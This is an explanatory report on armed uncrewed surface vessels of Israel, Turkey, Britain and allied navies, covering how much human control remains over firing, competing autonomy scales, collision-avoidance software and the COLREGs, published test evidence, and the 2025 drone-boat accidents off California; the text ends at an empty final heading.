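# Autonomy and human control over weapons on armed uncrewed surface vessels of Israel, Turkey, Britain and other allied navies

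## What armed surface drones are, and which of their tasks can be automated

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that sails with nobody aboard. The press usually calls USVs sea drones. A remote operator or onboard software steers the vessel, or the two share the work. Navies use USVs to patrol harbours, hunt mines, shadow other ships and gather intelligence, and a growing number are armed with machine guns, missiles, small attack drones or an explosive charge packed into the hull.

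Makers and navies also call many of these boats autonomous, but the word can refer to following a route, avoiding a collision, keeping a camera on a target or deciding to open fire. A boat called autonomous may follow a route by itself while a person does everything else.

The usual gun mount on an armed USV is a remote weapon station, a stabilised mount with its own cameras that holds a gun or missile. An operator elsewhere aims and fires it from a screen, while motors keep the barrel on the target as the hull pitches and rolls. Crewed warships and armoured vehicles carry the same kind of mount. A warship's gunner sits a few decks below the gun, but a USV's gunner may be on another ship or ashore, so every picture and command has to cross a radio or satellite link.

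"Allied" here covers the members of NATO and close partners outside it, such as Israel and Singapore.

### The boats

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, developed the Protector in response to attacks such as the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole from a small boat in 2000. It is a 9-metre rigid inflatable boat that reaches 50 knots (93 km/h) and carries a gun on Rafael's Mini-Typhoon remote weapon station. It was the first armed USV in operational service, and most of the early record of its use comes from Singapore. The Singaporean navy took Protectors to the Persian Gulf in 2005 to support coalition forces, and ran them for more than eight hours at a time on surveillance and force protection. Singapore's defence ministry says the boats operated from landing ships in the Gulf on maritime security and interdiction work, and were also deployed against piracy. It says people control the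 Protector remotely, from the shore or from ships at sea. In 2012 Rafael announced an 11-metre version with a wider choice of weapons.

Elbit Systems, another Israeli company, makes the Seagull, one of the two best-known Israeli armed uncrewed boats. It is 12 metres long and has a top speed of about 32 knots. Elbit designed it mainly to find mines and submarines, and offers it with a 12.7 mm remote weapon station and lightweight torpedoes.

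Ares Shipyard and the defence electronics company Meteksan developed Turkey's ULAQ and launched an 11-metre prototype in 2021. The Turkish Navy now operates the ULAQ 12, which can exceed 35 knots and carries a 7.62 mm or 12.7 mm machine gun on a remote weapon station, according to TurDef's *Türkiye’s ULAQ USV enters naval service with local engine*. Buyers can add surface-to-surface missiles. Qatar is the first export customer. The developers had finished firing tests with the 12.7 mm mount by January 2022 (Sariibrahimoglu, 2022).

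The Albatros-S, made by the Turkish company Aselsan, is a one-way attack boat that carries an explosive charge and blows up when it hits its target. It is 7.2 metres long and can reach 40 knots. Aselsan built it to attack in groups of up to eight, and one destroyed a target in a test off Mersin in October 2023.

Turkish companies brought out several more armed boats in 2026. In August, Aselsan and Ares launched TUFAN, another one-way attack boat (Ozberk, 2026, *TUFAN Kamikaze USV Launched at TEKNOFEST Mavi Vatan 2026*). In November, the ULAQ business released technical details of the ULAQ-6 KAMA, also a one-way boat, which can carry a charge of up to 200 kg (Yeni Akit, 2026, *Kamikaze İDA ULAQ-6 KAMA denizlerde fırtına gibi esiyor!*). At the Euronaval show the same month, the arms maker MKE showed a version of its PIRANA boat that launches small attack drones from tubes (Lariosa, 2026, *Türkiye's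 MKE Debuts PIRANA Armed USV Variant with Drone Payload*).

Turkey plans to buy 100 one-way explosive drone boats, according to Yaylali (2026) in *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval drones for swarm attacks*. Its navy has also worked uncrewed craft into the training and planning of a fleet exercise (Cazalet, 2026, *Denizkurdu-I/2026*) and held an exercise solely for uncrewed maritime systems (TRT Haber, *Milli deniz sistemleri TURNAs-2026'da nefes kesti*).

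Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Rattler is a 7.2-metre rigid inflatable boat, and SYOS Aerospace designed and built both the boat and its software, according to Naval Today's *Royal Navy tests uncrewed boats in warship escort drill* (2025). The Royal Navy had seven on trial by October 2025, and described cameras, sensors and "payload delivery" but no weapon or top speed (Royal Navy, 2025). Rattler is included here because it could carry weapons, though there is no public sign yet that it does.

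The K3 Scout, made by the British company Kraken Technology Group, is a fast boat about 8.4 metres long that can reach about 55 knots and carry different payloads, including weapons. As of November 2025, the Royal Navy had recently operated with it, according to Molinelli's *Royal Navy tests a swarm of 5 USVs alongside crewed ships* (2025). The Type 91, which exists only as a plan, would be a much larger uncrewed ship carrying missiles to add to the firepower of crewed warships.

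### The firing sequence

Using a weapon takes seven steps, and a navy can hand each of them to a person or to software.

1. Detect: a radar or camera picks up an object on the water.
2. Track: the system follows the object and works out its course and speed.
3. Identify: someone or something establishes what the object is, for example a fishing boat, a warship or an attack craft.
4. Select: one object among those in view becomes the target.
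5. Authorise: a person with the power to do so, or a rule fixed in advance, permits the attack.
6. Fire: the gun shoots, the missile leaves its tube, or the explosive boat commits to its run. The general term for this act is weapon release.
7. Assess: the cameras show whether the shot hit and whether to fire again.

Some of these steps are much harder to automate than others. Ordinary ship radars have detected and tracked other vessels automatically for decades. Identification is harder, because a small boat approaching fast may hold attackers or a family out fishing, and the two can look alike on radar. Authorisation depends partly on things no sensor on the boat measures, such as the orders in force that day. Firing is mechanically the easiest step, because an operator at a remote weapon station already fires by sending an electrical signal, and software could send the same signal. Where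 a boat does not fire by itself, it is usually because its designers or its navy chose to keep a person at that step, rather than because of an engineering limit.

Marketing language tends to blur these steps together. TurDef, for instance, credits ULAQ with a "built-in sensor-to-shooter chain" for finding, following and attacking surface targets. The phrase covers the first through sixth steps without specifying whether a person or the system performs each one.

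Three expressions describe how much control a person has over a system's use of force. With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the system can use force by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system uses force and nobody can intervene. Governments word their rules differently, but these expressions are used throughout the debate.

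The distinctions between a human in, on and out of the loop are not always clear in practice. An operator who approves every shot is in the loop even if software found the contact, labelled it hostile and aimed the gun, but that operator may be judging the software's label as much as the boat itself. An operator on the loop, who can intervene but does not approve each shot, needs enough time to react and a working data link. If the link drops, nobody can stop the system, and the operator is then out of the loop unless the boat's software holds fire.

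On a gunboat, steering and shooting are separate jobs, so a navy can automate the steering without automating the gun. A one-way attack boat, however, is itself the weapon, and the last stretch of steering is the attack. Even software that only steers such a boat to a set of coordinates may be completing an attack that a person approved some time before.

### One boat with automatic steering and a manual gun

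In a 2021 trial, the Royal Navy divided tasks between a frigate and an uncrewed boat. The boat was BAE Systems' uncrewed version of the Pacific 24, a rigid inflatable boat that British warships normally carry and sail with a crew. The navy connected the boat's control system to the frigate's operations room, which could then command the boat from up to 10 miles away. According to the Royal Navy, the boat carried out the ship's instructions autonomously. It performed basic missions, identified targets on the water, and cued its camera and remote weapon station to targets it was tracking.

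Software steered the boat, handled detection and tracking, did at least some of the identification, and pointed the gun. The navy did not describe any shot in this part of the trial, or any arrangement for software to fire one. A remote weapon station is designed to have an operator at the trigger, so people would presumably have selected the target, authorised the attack and fired. The navy did not say so, however, and public accounts of armed boats often leave this out.

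British industry guidance allows for the same split. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) is a voluntary code for what civilian regulators call maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. It contains a scale of "levels of control" from 0 to 5, which grew out of work by a European Defence Agency group:

- Level 0, crewed: operators aboard control the vessel.
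- Level 1, operated: a remote operator makes every decision.
- Level 2, directed: the system may suggest actions but acts only with an operator's command or permission.
- Level 3, delegated: the system announces what it intends to do, and the operator has a certain time to veto it.
- Level 4, monitored: the system decides, acts and reports afterwards, and the operator may watch.
- Level 5, autonomous: the system decides and acts without notifying anyone.

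The society notes that the level can differ between functions on one vessel. For example, a boat might navigate at level 4 while an operator controls its payload at level 2. If the payload is a gun, the boat steers itself but cannot fire without permission. Level 2 corresponds to a human in the loop. Level 3 is a fairly strict form of human on the loop, since the gun would fire unless someone objected in time. Level 4 is harder to classify because the operator "may monitor the events", which could mean watching closely or not watching at all.

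The level can change during a voyage as well. In the society's example, a boat runs at level 1 where a traffic service manages shipping and at level 4 on passage across open ocean. (A ninth version of the code has since come out, as the society reports in *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*.)

### Why a single level of autonomy misleads

People who write about these boats still tend to rate each one's autonomy with a single number, usually taken from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out four degrees of autonomy. At degree one, seafarers are aboard and some processes run automatically. At degree two, people control the ship from another location, but seafarers remain aboard. At degree three, people control the ship remotely and no seafarers are aboard. At degree four,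 the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO drew up this list to review its treaties. It needed to know, for example, how a rule that mentions the master or the crew would apply to a ship with nobody on the bridge. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether anyone is aboard. Crossley (2026), writing for the insurer West in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, points out that the degrees are not mandatory and that IMO never meant them for classifying conventional ships. The Society of Maritime Industries adds that they do not form a hierarchy and that a ship may operate at more than one degree in a single voyage.

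A higher degree on the IMO list does not necessarily mean more automation. Degree three differs from degree two only in having no seafarers on board, so a boat with no automation beyond a radio-controlled rudder would count as degree three. People still treat the list as a ranking. BAE Systems' *Uncrewed Surface Vessel* page, for instance, advertises a boat capable of the "highest" IMO level, degree four.

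Molinelli reports that remote control is technically known as "Autonomy Level 3", and full autonomy as level 4. On its own, that label would probably lead a reader to think a remotely controlled boat was mostly autonomous. Among British boats, this matters most for Rattler. The Royal Navy says a two-person team runs each Rattler, with one person piloting it and the other operating its onboard systems. It adds that crews can program routes and missions in advance, and that the boats will operate without direct human control "in time".

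Molinelli does not name the document the scale comes from, and there are two candidates. One is a British military scale that the Society of Maritime Industries prints as "MoD Maritime Levels of Automation" and attributes to the Royal Navy. It gives each system a number and a letter. The number, from 1 to 4, describes the automation: none, following tasks, seeking goals, or planning and acting on the operator's broad intent. The letter, from A to D, describes the oversight: control from aboard, close control from elsewhere, loose control from elsewhere, or none. State 3 on this scale means that the boat carries out largely pre-programmed missions to reach a defined goal, such as surveying an area or intercepting a target. The scale does not fit Molinelli's description, because the letter, not the number, shows whether a boat is remotely controlled.

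Rattler's "Level 3" is most likely IMO's degree three under a slightly different name, rather than a level on the British military scale. Its description matches the IMO list almost word for word. In the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), its maritime regulator tells the armed forces to use IMO's definitions of the degrees of autonomy. Molinelli also switches to the phrase "Degree 3 autonomy" when discussing other British boats. The link to IMO is an inference from the wording, since neither the navy nor Molinelli makes it explicitly.

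Even people who use the IMO's term "degree three" disagree about its meaning. Tringham, in *Royal Navy MASTT team charts new autonomy milestone for RNMB Apollo*, defines it as "conditional autonomy", in which a system performs most tasks independently under certain conditions. Apollo, a 12-metre minehunting craft, ran a pre-programmed mission and planned paths around hazards while a team ashore kept remote control. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) describes a civilian degree-three boat as one that can handle itself in most instances, while an operator monitors it at all times and takes over where necessary. Both boats do considerably more for themselves than a remote-controlled boat has to, but all three are called degree three.

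| Scale or source | What "3" means | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| IMO's degrees of autonomy | Remote control with no seafarers aboard | Controls and operates the ship from elsewhere |
| Levels of control, Society of Maritime Industries | The system announces an action, then takes it | Can veto the action for a certain time |
| MoD Maritime Levels of Automation | The system seeks a defined goal on a largely pre-programmed mission | Depends on a separate letter, A to D |
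| Tringham on "degree 3" | The system does most tasks itself under certain conditions | Keeps remote control from the shore |

On these definitions, a Rattler with a pilot at the controls would be a 3 on IMO's list and a 1 or 2 on the levels of control. On the military scale it would be roughly a 2B, meaning simple automation under continuous control from elsewhere. The same boat could move towards 3C later the same day if it followed a pre-programmed route with looser supervision.

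The military scale is the most informative because it separates what the software does from how closely a person watches. But it gives the whole system one label, so a boat marked 3C might have a gun under strict manual control, a gun that fires by itself, or no gun. None of the scale's examples mentions shooting at a vessel, although one example for state 4 is clearing mine-like objects.

IMO has itself moved towards describing autonomy by function. In May 2026 it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code for cargo ships. Shipping Australia (2026) explains that, under the new approach, each function is assessed by how it works, within what limits and under whose supervision, instead of the whole ship being placed in a degree of autonomy. Kasimatis, in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*,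 written for the classification society DNV, says the practical reason is that owners will introduce autonomy one function and one system at a time.

An owner who follows the code has to record which functions are autonomous and which are remotely operated, whether a human or software performs each task, who supervises it, and where those people are. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction, because the IMO defines an autonomous function as one that runs without human intervention but also requires human oversight of it. Friedman therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Whether that is right depends largely on whether intervention means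 taking part in each decision, as a human in the loop does, or only being able to interrupt, as a human on the loop can.

The code does not apply to warships, so no navy has to fill in such a record for an armed boat, but the same questions could easily be applied to one. For the Pacific 24 trial, a record based on public information would list software for steering, tracking and pointing the gun, and would leave the entry for firing blank. The Ministry of Defence's guide to registering uncrewed vessels already covers autonomy and weapons under separate headings, with weapons listed among the hazards of the payload.

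## How the boats steer themselves and avoid collisions

Software steered the Pacific 24 in the 2021 trial, but how much work steering leaves to a person varies widely. An operator may steer with a joystick or, at the other extreme, pick out a vessel on the screen and order the boat to intercept it, leaving the software to work out every course and speed. Many armed USVs have several modes, and the operator can switch between them during a voyage. Collision avoidance is a separate function, which a boat may have or lack in any mode.

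### Steering modes

In manual steering, the operator decides where the boat goes, using a joystick or wheel and a throttle, and the boat's computer only relays the commands to the engine and the rudder or water jet. The operator steers by camera pictures, radar and a chart, which arrive slightly late over the data link. Rafael's *Protector USV*, an undated set of slides, lists manual control among the boat's steering modes and shows one console for driving the boat and another for its weapons and other equipment. The shore station for Turkey's ULAQ splits the work the same way, according to Naval Technology. On Britain's Rattler, one member of the two-person team acts as pilot.

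For heading hold, which Rafael calls "Course & Speed", the operator enters a heading and a speed, such as 090 degrees (due east) and 15 knots. An autopilot keeps comparing the compass heading with the ordered one and corrects the steering. Merchant ships have had autopilots like this since the 1920s. The software controls only the direction the bow points, so wind and current can still push the boat sideways off its path. Heading hold is documented most clearly for the Protector. Descriptions of Turkish and British boats tend to omit it, probably because it is too basic to advertise, but any boat that follows a route must be able to hold a heading. Rafael also lists "LOS Steering" without explaining it. In ship control, LOS (line-of-sight) steering usually means steering towards an aim point some distance ahead.

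The operator enters one or more waypoints, which are positions on the chart, usually with a speed for each leg. The software works out the heading to the next point, corrects for drift, and turns onto the next leg when the boat gets close enough. It normally gets the boat's position from satellite navigation. The Protector can run to a single waypoint or follow a route of several, and the Royal Navy says crews can program Rattler's routes in advance. On Singapore's newer patrol boat, the 16.9-metre MARSEC (short for "maritime security"), the operator also sets the mission and plots the course, then leaves the boat to follow it (Tham, 2025, *Navy’s unmanned vessels patrolling S’pore waters*).

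A boat following a waypoint route without collision-avoidance software will hit an anchored fishing boat in its path unless the operator intervenes. Rafael's list of steering modes for the Protector does not include automatic avoidance, which suggests that the operator has to steer it around obstacles.

With preset behaviours, the software produces the waypoints itself. For a patrol, the operator marks out an area. For an intercept, the operator selects a vessel on the screen, and the software predicts where it is going, picks a meeting point and recalculates as the vessel turns. To follow a vessel, the operator also sets a distance to keep from it. The software uses the same arithmetic to intercept a vessel as to avoid a collision, but it looks for a course that reduces the closest approach to zero or to a chosen distance.

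The best-documented example of these behaviours is an armed 40-foot (12-metre) American boat, described in NAVSEA's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019). It used radar and video to find and track other vessels, and could patrol, intercept and chase automatically. Its operators decided whether to engage.

Public descriptions of Israeli, Turkish and British boats are vaguer:

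- İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said a planned anti-submarine version of ULAQ would patrol an area autonomously while the operator decided on any use of weapons, according to TurDef's *ULAQ for Anti Submarine Warfare*. In Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW*, the shipyard Ares says ULAQ can work either in a "fully autonomous mode" or under an operator's direct control.
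- Turkey's Albatros-S can keep formation with other boats of its type while steering round obstacles, and also has semi-autonomous and remote-controlled modes, according to Overt Defense's *Turkey Demonstrates Swarm Attack Capabilities of ALBATROS-S Kamikaze USVs* (2023).
- In Elbit Systems' *Seagull USV*, the company calls its boat "fully autonomous" but names no patrol or intercept behaviour. It does say that one control station can run two Seagulls at once, which suggests that neither needs constant hand steering.
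- The Royal Navy's account of Rattler names no such behaviours either.

### From sensors to a predicted collision

The software has to detect another vessel before it can avoid it. Radar gives the distance and bearing of anything that reflects radio waves, even in darkness and fog, but small wooden and fibreglass boats reflect weakly. Cameras show what an object is and which way it is facing, but they measure distance poorly. Many ships also carry an automatic identification system (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed.

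AIS is precise, but only some vessels have it. International rules, set out in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), require it on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. Most small fishing boats and yachts fall outside those limits, and a crew that wants to hide can switch off its transponder, so a patrol boat looking for smugglers or attackers cannot rely on AIS.

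Armed boats carry different combinations of these sensors. The Protector has radar, a day-and-night camera mount and an all-round navigation camera, according to Army Recognition's *Euronaval Online 2020 Rafael presents its combat proven Protector USV* (2020). MARSEC combines its own sensors with charts, AIS and differential GPS (a more accurate form of satellite positioning), according to *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025) by DSTA, Singapore's defence technology agency. Janes lists radar, lidar (which measures distance with a laser), and infrared and ordinary cameras for a later version of ULAQ. Aselsan shows a similar set, plus sonar, in its common design for uncrewed boats.

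The software then has to determine whether a radar echo, a shape in the camera picture and an AIS message all come from the same vessel. If they do, it combines them into one fused track, a running estimate of that vessel's position, course and speed. Every later step depends on this track being right, but the software may mistakenly merge two boats that are close together or split one boat into two.

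Next, the software predicts how close the two vessels will come if neither changes course or speed. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to the USV, and let v be the other vessel's velocity minus the USV's velocity. The time until the closest approach is

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the distance between the vessels at that moment is

d = |r + vt|

The dot product r·v is the product of the two east-west components plus the product of the two north-south components. If t is negative, the vessels have passed their closest point and are moving apart. If v is zero, they are moving at the same speed and in the same direction, so the distance between them stays constant.

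Suppose a USV is heading north at 20 knots. Another vessel is 2 nautical miles east and 2 nautical miles north of it, heading west at 20 knots. With east first and north second, the other vessel's position relative to the USV is r = (2, 2). Its velocity is (−20, 0) and the USV's is (0, 20), so the relative velocity is v = (−20, −20). Then r·v = −80 and |v|² = 800, so the time to closest approach is t = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes. At that time r + vt = (0, 0), so the distance between them is d = 0 and the vessels collide.

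Seen from the USV, the other vessel stays 45° to the right of the bow and appears larger as it approaches. Sailors learn to treat a steady bearing as the sign of a collision course. They also learn to use the same two quantities as the software, the distance and time of the closest approach. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a US Navy training system in which students report both for each simulated encounter.

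Small errors in the track can make the software predict a near miss when the vessels will collide. If the other vessel is making 20 knots but the software estimates 18, the formula predicts a miss of about 0.15 miles, or 275 metres. Software therefore has to react to any predicted distance below a safety margin. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans around a vessel only when both t and d fall below set thresholds. The software also enlarges the range of courses and speeds it treats as dangerous, to allow for errors in the other vessel's position and velocity.

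### Which vessel gives way

Once the software predicts a collision, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) determine what each vessel should do. Seven of these rules cover most encounters.

| Rule | What it requires | What software needs to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| 5, lookout | A proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means | Sensors covering every direction, and some way of hearing sound signals |
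| 8, action to avoid collision | Action in ample time, large enough for the other vessel to notice, that leaves a safe distance | Numbers for "ample", "large enough" and "safe", which the rule does not give |
| 13, overtaking | A vessel coming up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam keeps clear | The direction in which the other vessel is pointing |
| 14, head-on | Vessels on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard (right) | A cut-off angle for "nearly" |
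| 15, crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear, and avoids crossing ahead if it can | The bearing of the other vessel |
| 16, give-way vessel | Early and substantial action | The same missing numbers as for Rule 8 |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed, with permission to act if the other vessel is not giving way, and a duty to act if the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone | A judgement about when the other vessel has failed to act |

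Programmers have to fill these gaps. The software in *Staying on Spec* (2026), for instance, counts an approach as head-on when the other vessel comes from within 10° either side of the bow. Rules 13 to 17 apply only when the vessels are in sight of one another. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither vessel has the right to hold its course, so the software needs data on visibility.

In the example above, the other vessel is on the USV's starboard side. Under Rule 15 the USV must give way, and under Rule 17 the other vessel should hold its course and speed. If the USV slows at once to 10 knots, v becomes (−20, −10). The vessels are then closest after 7.2 minutes, about 0.9 miles apart, and the other vessel passes ahead of the USV. The next table compares this with other choices, assuming for simplicity that the USV can turn or slow instantly.

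| What the USV does | Closest approach if it acts at once | Closest approach if it waits 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | Collision | Collision |
| Slows to 10 knots | 0.9 miles | 0.4 miles |
| Turns 45° to starboard | 1.1 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Turns 45° to port (left) | 1.1 miles | 0.5 miles |

Waiting for half the available time halves the distance, which is why Rules 8 and 16 require early action. The two turns give the same distance, but the starboard turn takes the USV behind the other vessel, while the port turn takes it across the other vessel's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. Software that only maximised distance would therefore not favour the legal turn.

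Patil and colleagues at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping include the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, in the calculation. Their software identifies all the velocities that would lead to a collision, then picks the safe velocity closest to the planned one, on whichever side the COLREGs require. If no safe velocity is left, it stops the boat.

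A different approach is to penalise breaches of the rules. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries out many possible thruster commands in a fast simulation, predicts how other vessels will respond to each, and gives more weight to the commands with the lowest total penalty. This lets the boat break a rule when no lawful manoeuvre exists. Rule 2(b) of the COLREGs gives this some support, because it allows a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. However, someone has to set the penalty for each breach, and a badly chosen penalty could make the boat break rules too readily.

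### Why good seamanship is hard to code

Rule 8 also requires a vessel to act with regard to "good seamanship", and Rule 2 holds crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires. Neither rule lists the precautions. An experienced skipper slows down near small boats so that the wake does not swamp them, and expects a ferry to turn when it nears its terminal. A programmer could write a rule for either case, but could not list every case in advance.

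*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that even a more specific term such as "safe distance" has no standard numerical definition, which makes it hard to turn into code and hard to check whether the code complies. A passing distance of 0.4 miles might be generous in a harbour approach but alarming to the master of a tanker in open water.

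The COLREGs also deal with vessels only in pairs, as *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) emphasises. Suppose a third vessel approaches the USV in the example from its port side. The USV should now hold its course for the vessel on its left and change course for the vessel on its right. The regulations do not resolve this conflict, so human crews use judgement and sometimes the radio. The study proposes a formal way to extend the pairwise rules to any number of vessels.

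People also break the rules, so software that assumes everyone else will obey them is unsafe. The review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. This arguably favours automation, because software does not get tired or distracted. But it also makes Rule 17, on when to stop trusting the other vessel, very important, and that rule is one of the hardest to express as a number.

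### Published tests of collision avoidance

Elbit said in 2021 that new cameras and navigation software let the Seagull comply with the COLREGs in dense harbours and heavy traffic, according to Naval News' *New Feature Improves Autonomy and Safety of Elbit Systems’ Seagull USV*. Aselsan lists COLREG safety as a feature of its uncrewed boats. Neither company supports its claim with a number of encounters or a failure rate.

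Singapore has published more about how its boats avoid collisions. Its MARSEC boats began operational patrols in January 2025 in the Singapore Strait, where more than 1,000 vessels pass each day. Their avoidance software follows fixed rules so that other crews can predict what the boats will do. The defence ministry's *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised* (MINDEF, 2025) reports that the software completed over 12 million km of simulated travel without a collision, which the ministry equates to 26 years of real-world testing. The boats also ran for more than 1,000 hours at sea without anyone needing to intervene. Tham adds that a safety crew was aboard during the sea trials, which took place by day and night and in all weather conditions.

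These are the strongest public figures for any armed boat covered here, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 26-year figure works out at about 28 knots, day and night, so it measures only distance, and a boat can cover many simulated kilometres without meeting a difficult combination of ships. When an event never happens in 1,000 hours of sea trials, a standard statistical rule excludes only rates above about 3 per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The boat could therefore still need help about once every two weeks of continuous running. The ministry does not give the number of close encounters, which would be more useful than either figure. After patrols began, the flotilla's commander said the navy was still assessing how the boats interact with other vessels, according to Naval News' *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways* (2025).

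DSTA says its engineers had to develop their own test method because no global standard existed. Researchers share some tests, but most are simulations. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) uses the 22 Imazu encounters, a widely used set of high-risk situations, and scores software on measures such as the minimum passing distance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a tougher approach, in which a program searches for movements by other ships that cause the avoidance system to fail. An hour of this searching could reveal more than thousands of kilometres of sailing through ordinary traffic.

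Few trials on real water have published counts. Trevisan and colleagues ran two scaled-down boats through ten head-on and ten crossing encounters outdoors, with no collisions or rule violations. Their software had earlier completed 780 simulated runs without a collision. Twenty encounters are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about one in seven. Both boats were the researchers' own prototypes, and they followed traffic rules for city canals.

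The American shipbuilder HII completed a larger military test programme in 2026 with its Watcher, a small interceptor developed from its Romulus-25 boat for the US Marine Corps. The Watcher can carry 454 kg up to 1,000 nautical miles. In December 2025, HII delivered two for testing. Sea trials tested their autonomous behaviour, seakeeping, performance and operation in degraded environments, and the government led assessments of their autonomy, according to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026).

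The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, concluded that Watcher had shown it was suitable for crossing hundreds of miles of contested water autonomously, loitering while watching for threats, and sprinting to intercept a manoeuvring, uncooperative vessel. HII quotes the unit's memorandum in Seapower's *HII/MetalCraft Marine Autonomous ROMULUS USV with HII Autonomy* (2026). This is better evidence than a maker's brochure, because a government customer judged the results. But the announcement omits how many encounters the boats had with other traffic, how often people intervened, and whether the boats obeyed the COLREGs, so it is little evidence of how safely Watcher operates among other ships.

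### The accidents off California

In July 2025, two uncrewed boats collided during a US Navy test off California. Jeans reported for Reuters that August that one boat stalled unexpectedly and, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Based on the video, The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the drifting boat as probably a Saronic Corsair and the one that hit it as probably a BlackSea GARC. BlackSea had already delivered more than 100 GARCs.

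A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea boat during a separate test when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive reports that someone had accidentally sent a command that started the engine.

A source with direct knowledge told Jeans that software failures and human error caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. After the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

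A stationary boat should be the easiest kind to avoid, since there is no difficult question about who gives way. The July collision must therefore have resulted from a more basic failure. The moving boat may not have detected the other one, its avoidance software may have been off, or a command to turn may not have reached the engine. The cause is not clear from public accounts. The collision also shows a weakness in the common fallback of stopping when something goes wrong, because a stopped boat depends on everything around it to keep clear.

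### Crowded water, heavy seas and jamming

In crowded water, each additional vessel rules out more courses and speeds. Software that assumes every other vessel will keep going straight may find no safe option and stop in the middle of the traffic. Trevisan and colleagues try to avoid this by predicting how other vessels will make room. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) is more cautious and assumes the worst from every nearby vessel. This prevented collisions in situations that the COLREGs do not cover, but the boats resolved encounters more efficiently when they also used COLREG-based behaviour.

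*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a deliberately difficult simulation in which ten ships all cross or meet the USV's route at close quarters. Simulations like this can show that a method copes with many ships at once, but not how real crews would react to an uncrewed boat weaving between them.

Heavy seas affect both the boat and its sensors. Rafael says the Protector performs fully up to sea state 3 (waves up to about 1.25 metres) and with limits in sea state 5 (waves of 2.5 to 4 metres). It gives top speeds in nearly calm water of 30 knots for the 9-metre boat and 40 knots for the 11-metre one, well below the 50 knots often quoted. Waves also produce false radar echoes that can hide a small boat, and they make cameras pitch and roll. A light, fast boat may leave the water and be unable to steer until it lands.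 In the California video, the moving boat hit a wave and rode out of the water just before the collision.

Jamming satellite navigation affects route-following much more than avoiding other vessels. Radar measures distance and bearing from the boat itself, so the software can still calculate a closest approach. However, the software can no longer place the boat exactly on the chart, which makes it harder to follow a route or stay clear of shallow water. If it has to estimate the boat's position from compass heading and speed through the water, an unmeasured 1-knot current will put the estimate off by a nautical mile after an hour.

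AIS becomes less reliable too, because other ships in the area get their positions from the same satellites. Spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals, may be more dangerous than jamming because the boat may not detect it. AIS messages can also be faked. IMO has adopted a newer system, VDES, that adds authentication to make this harder, and expects the rules for it to take effect in January 2028 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

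Turkish companies make the strongest claims about operating under jamming. Aselsan says the Albatros-S can continue its task autonomously without communications or satellite navigation, according to Overt Defense's *First Phase of ASELSAN’s Swarm USV Project Albatros-S Completed* (2021). Caspian Post's *ASELSAN Unveils TUFAN Naval Drone for Swarm Warfare* reports that the company intends the newer TUFAN to do the same. Neither article explains how the boats find their position without satellites or how far off course they drift. The data link can also fail while satellite navigation still works, so what a boat does when it loses its operator is a separate problem.

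### The code for autonomous ships

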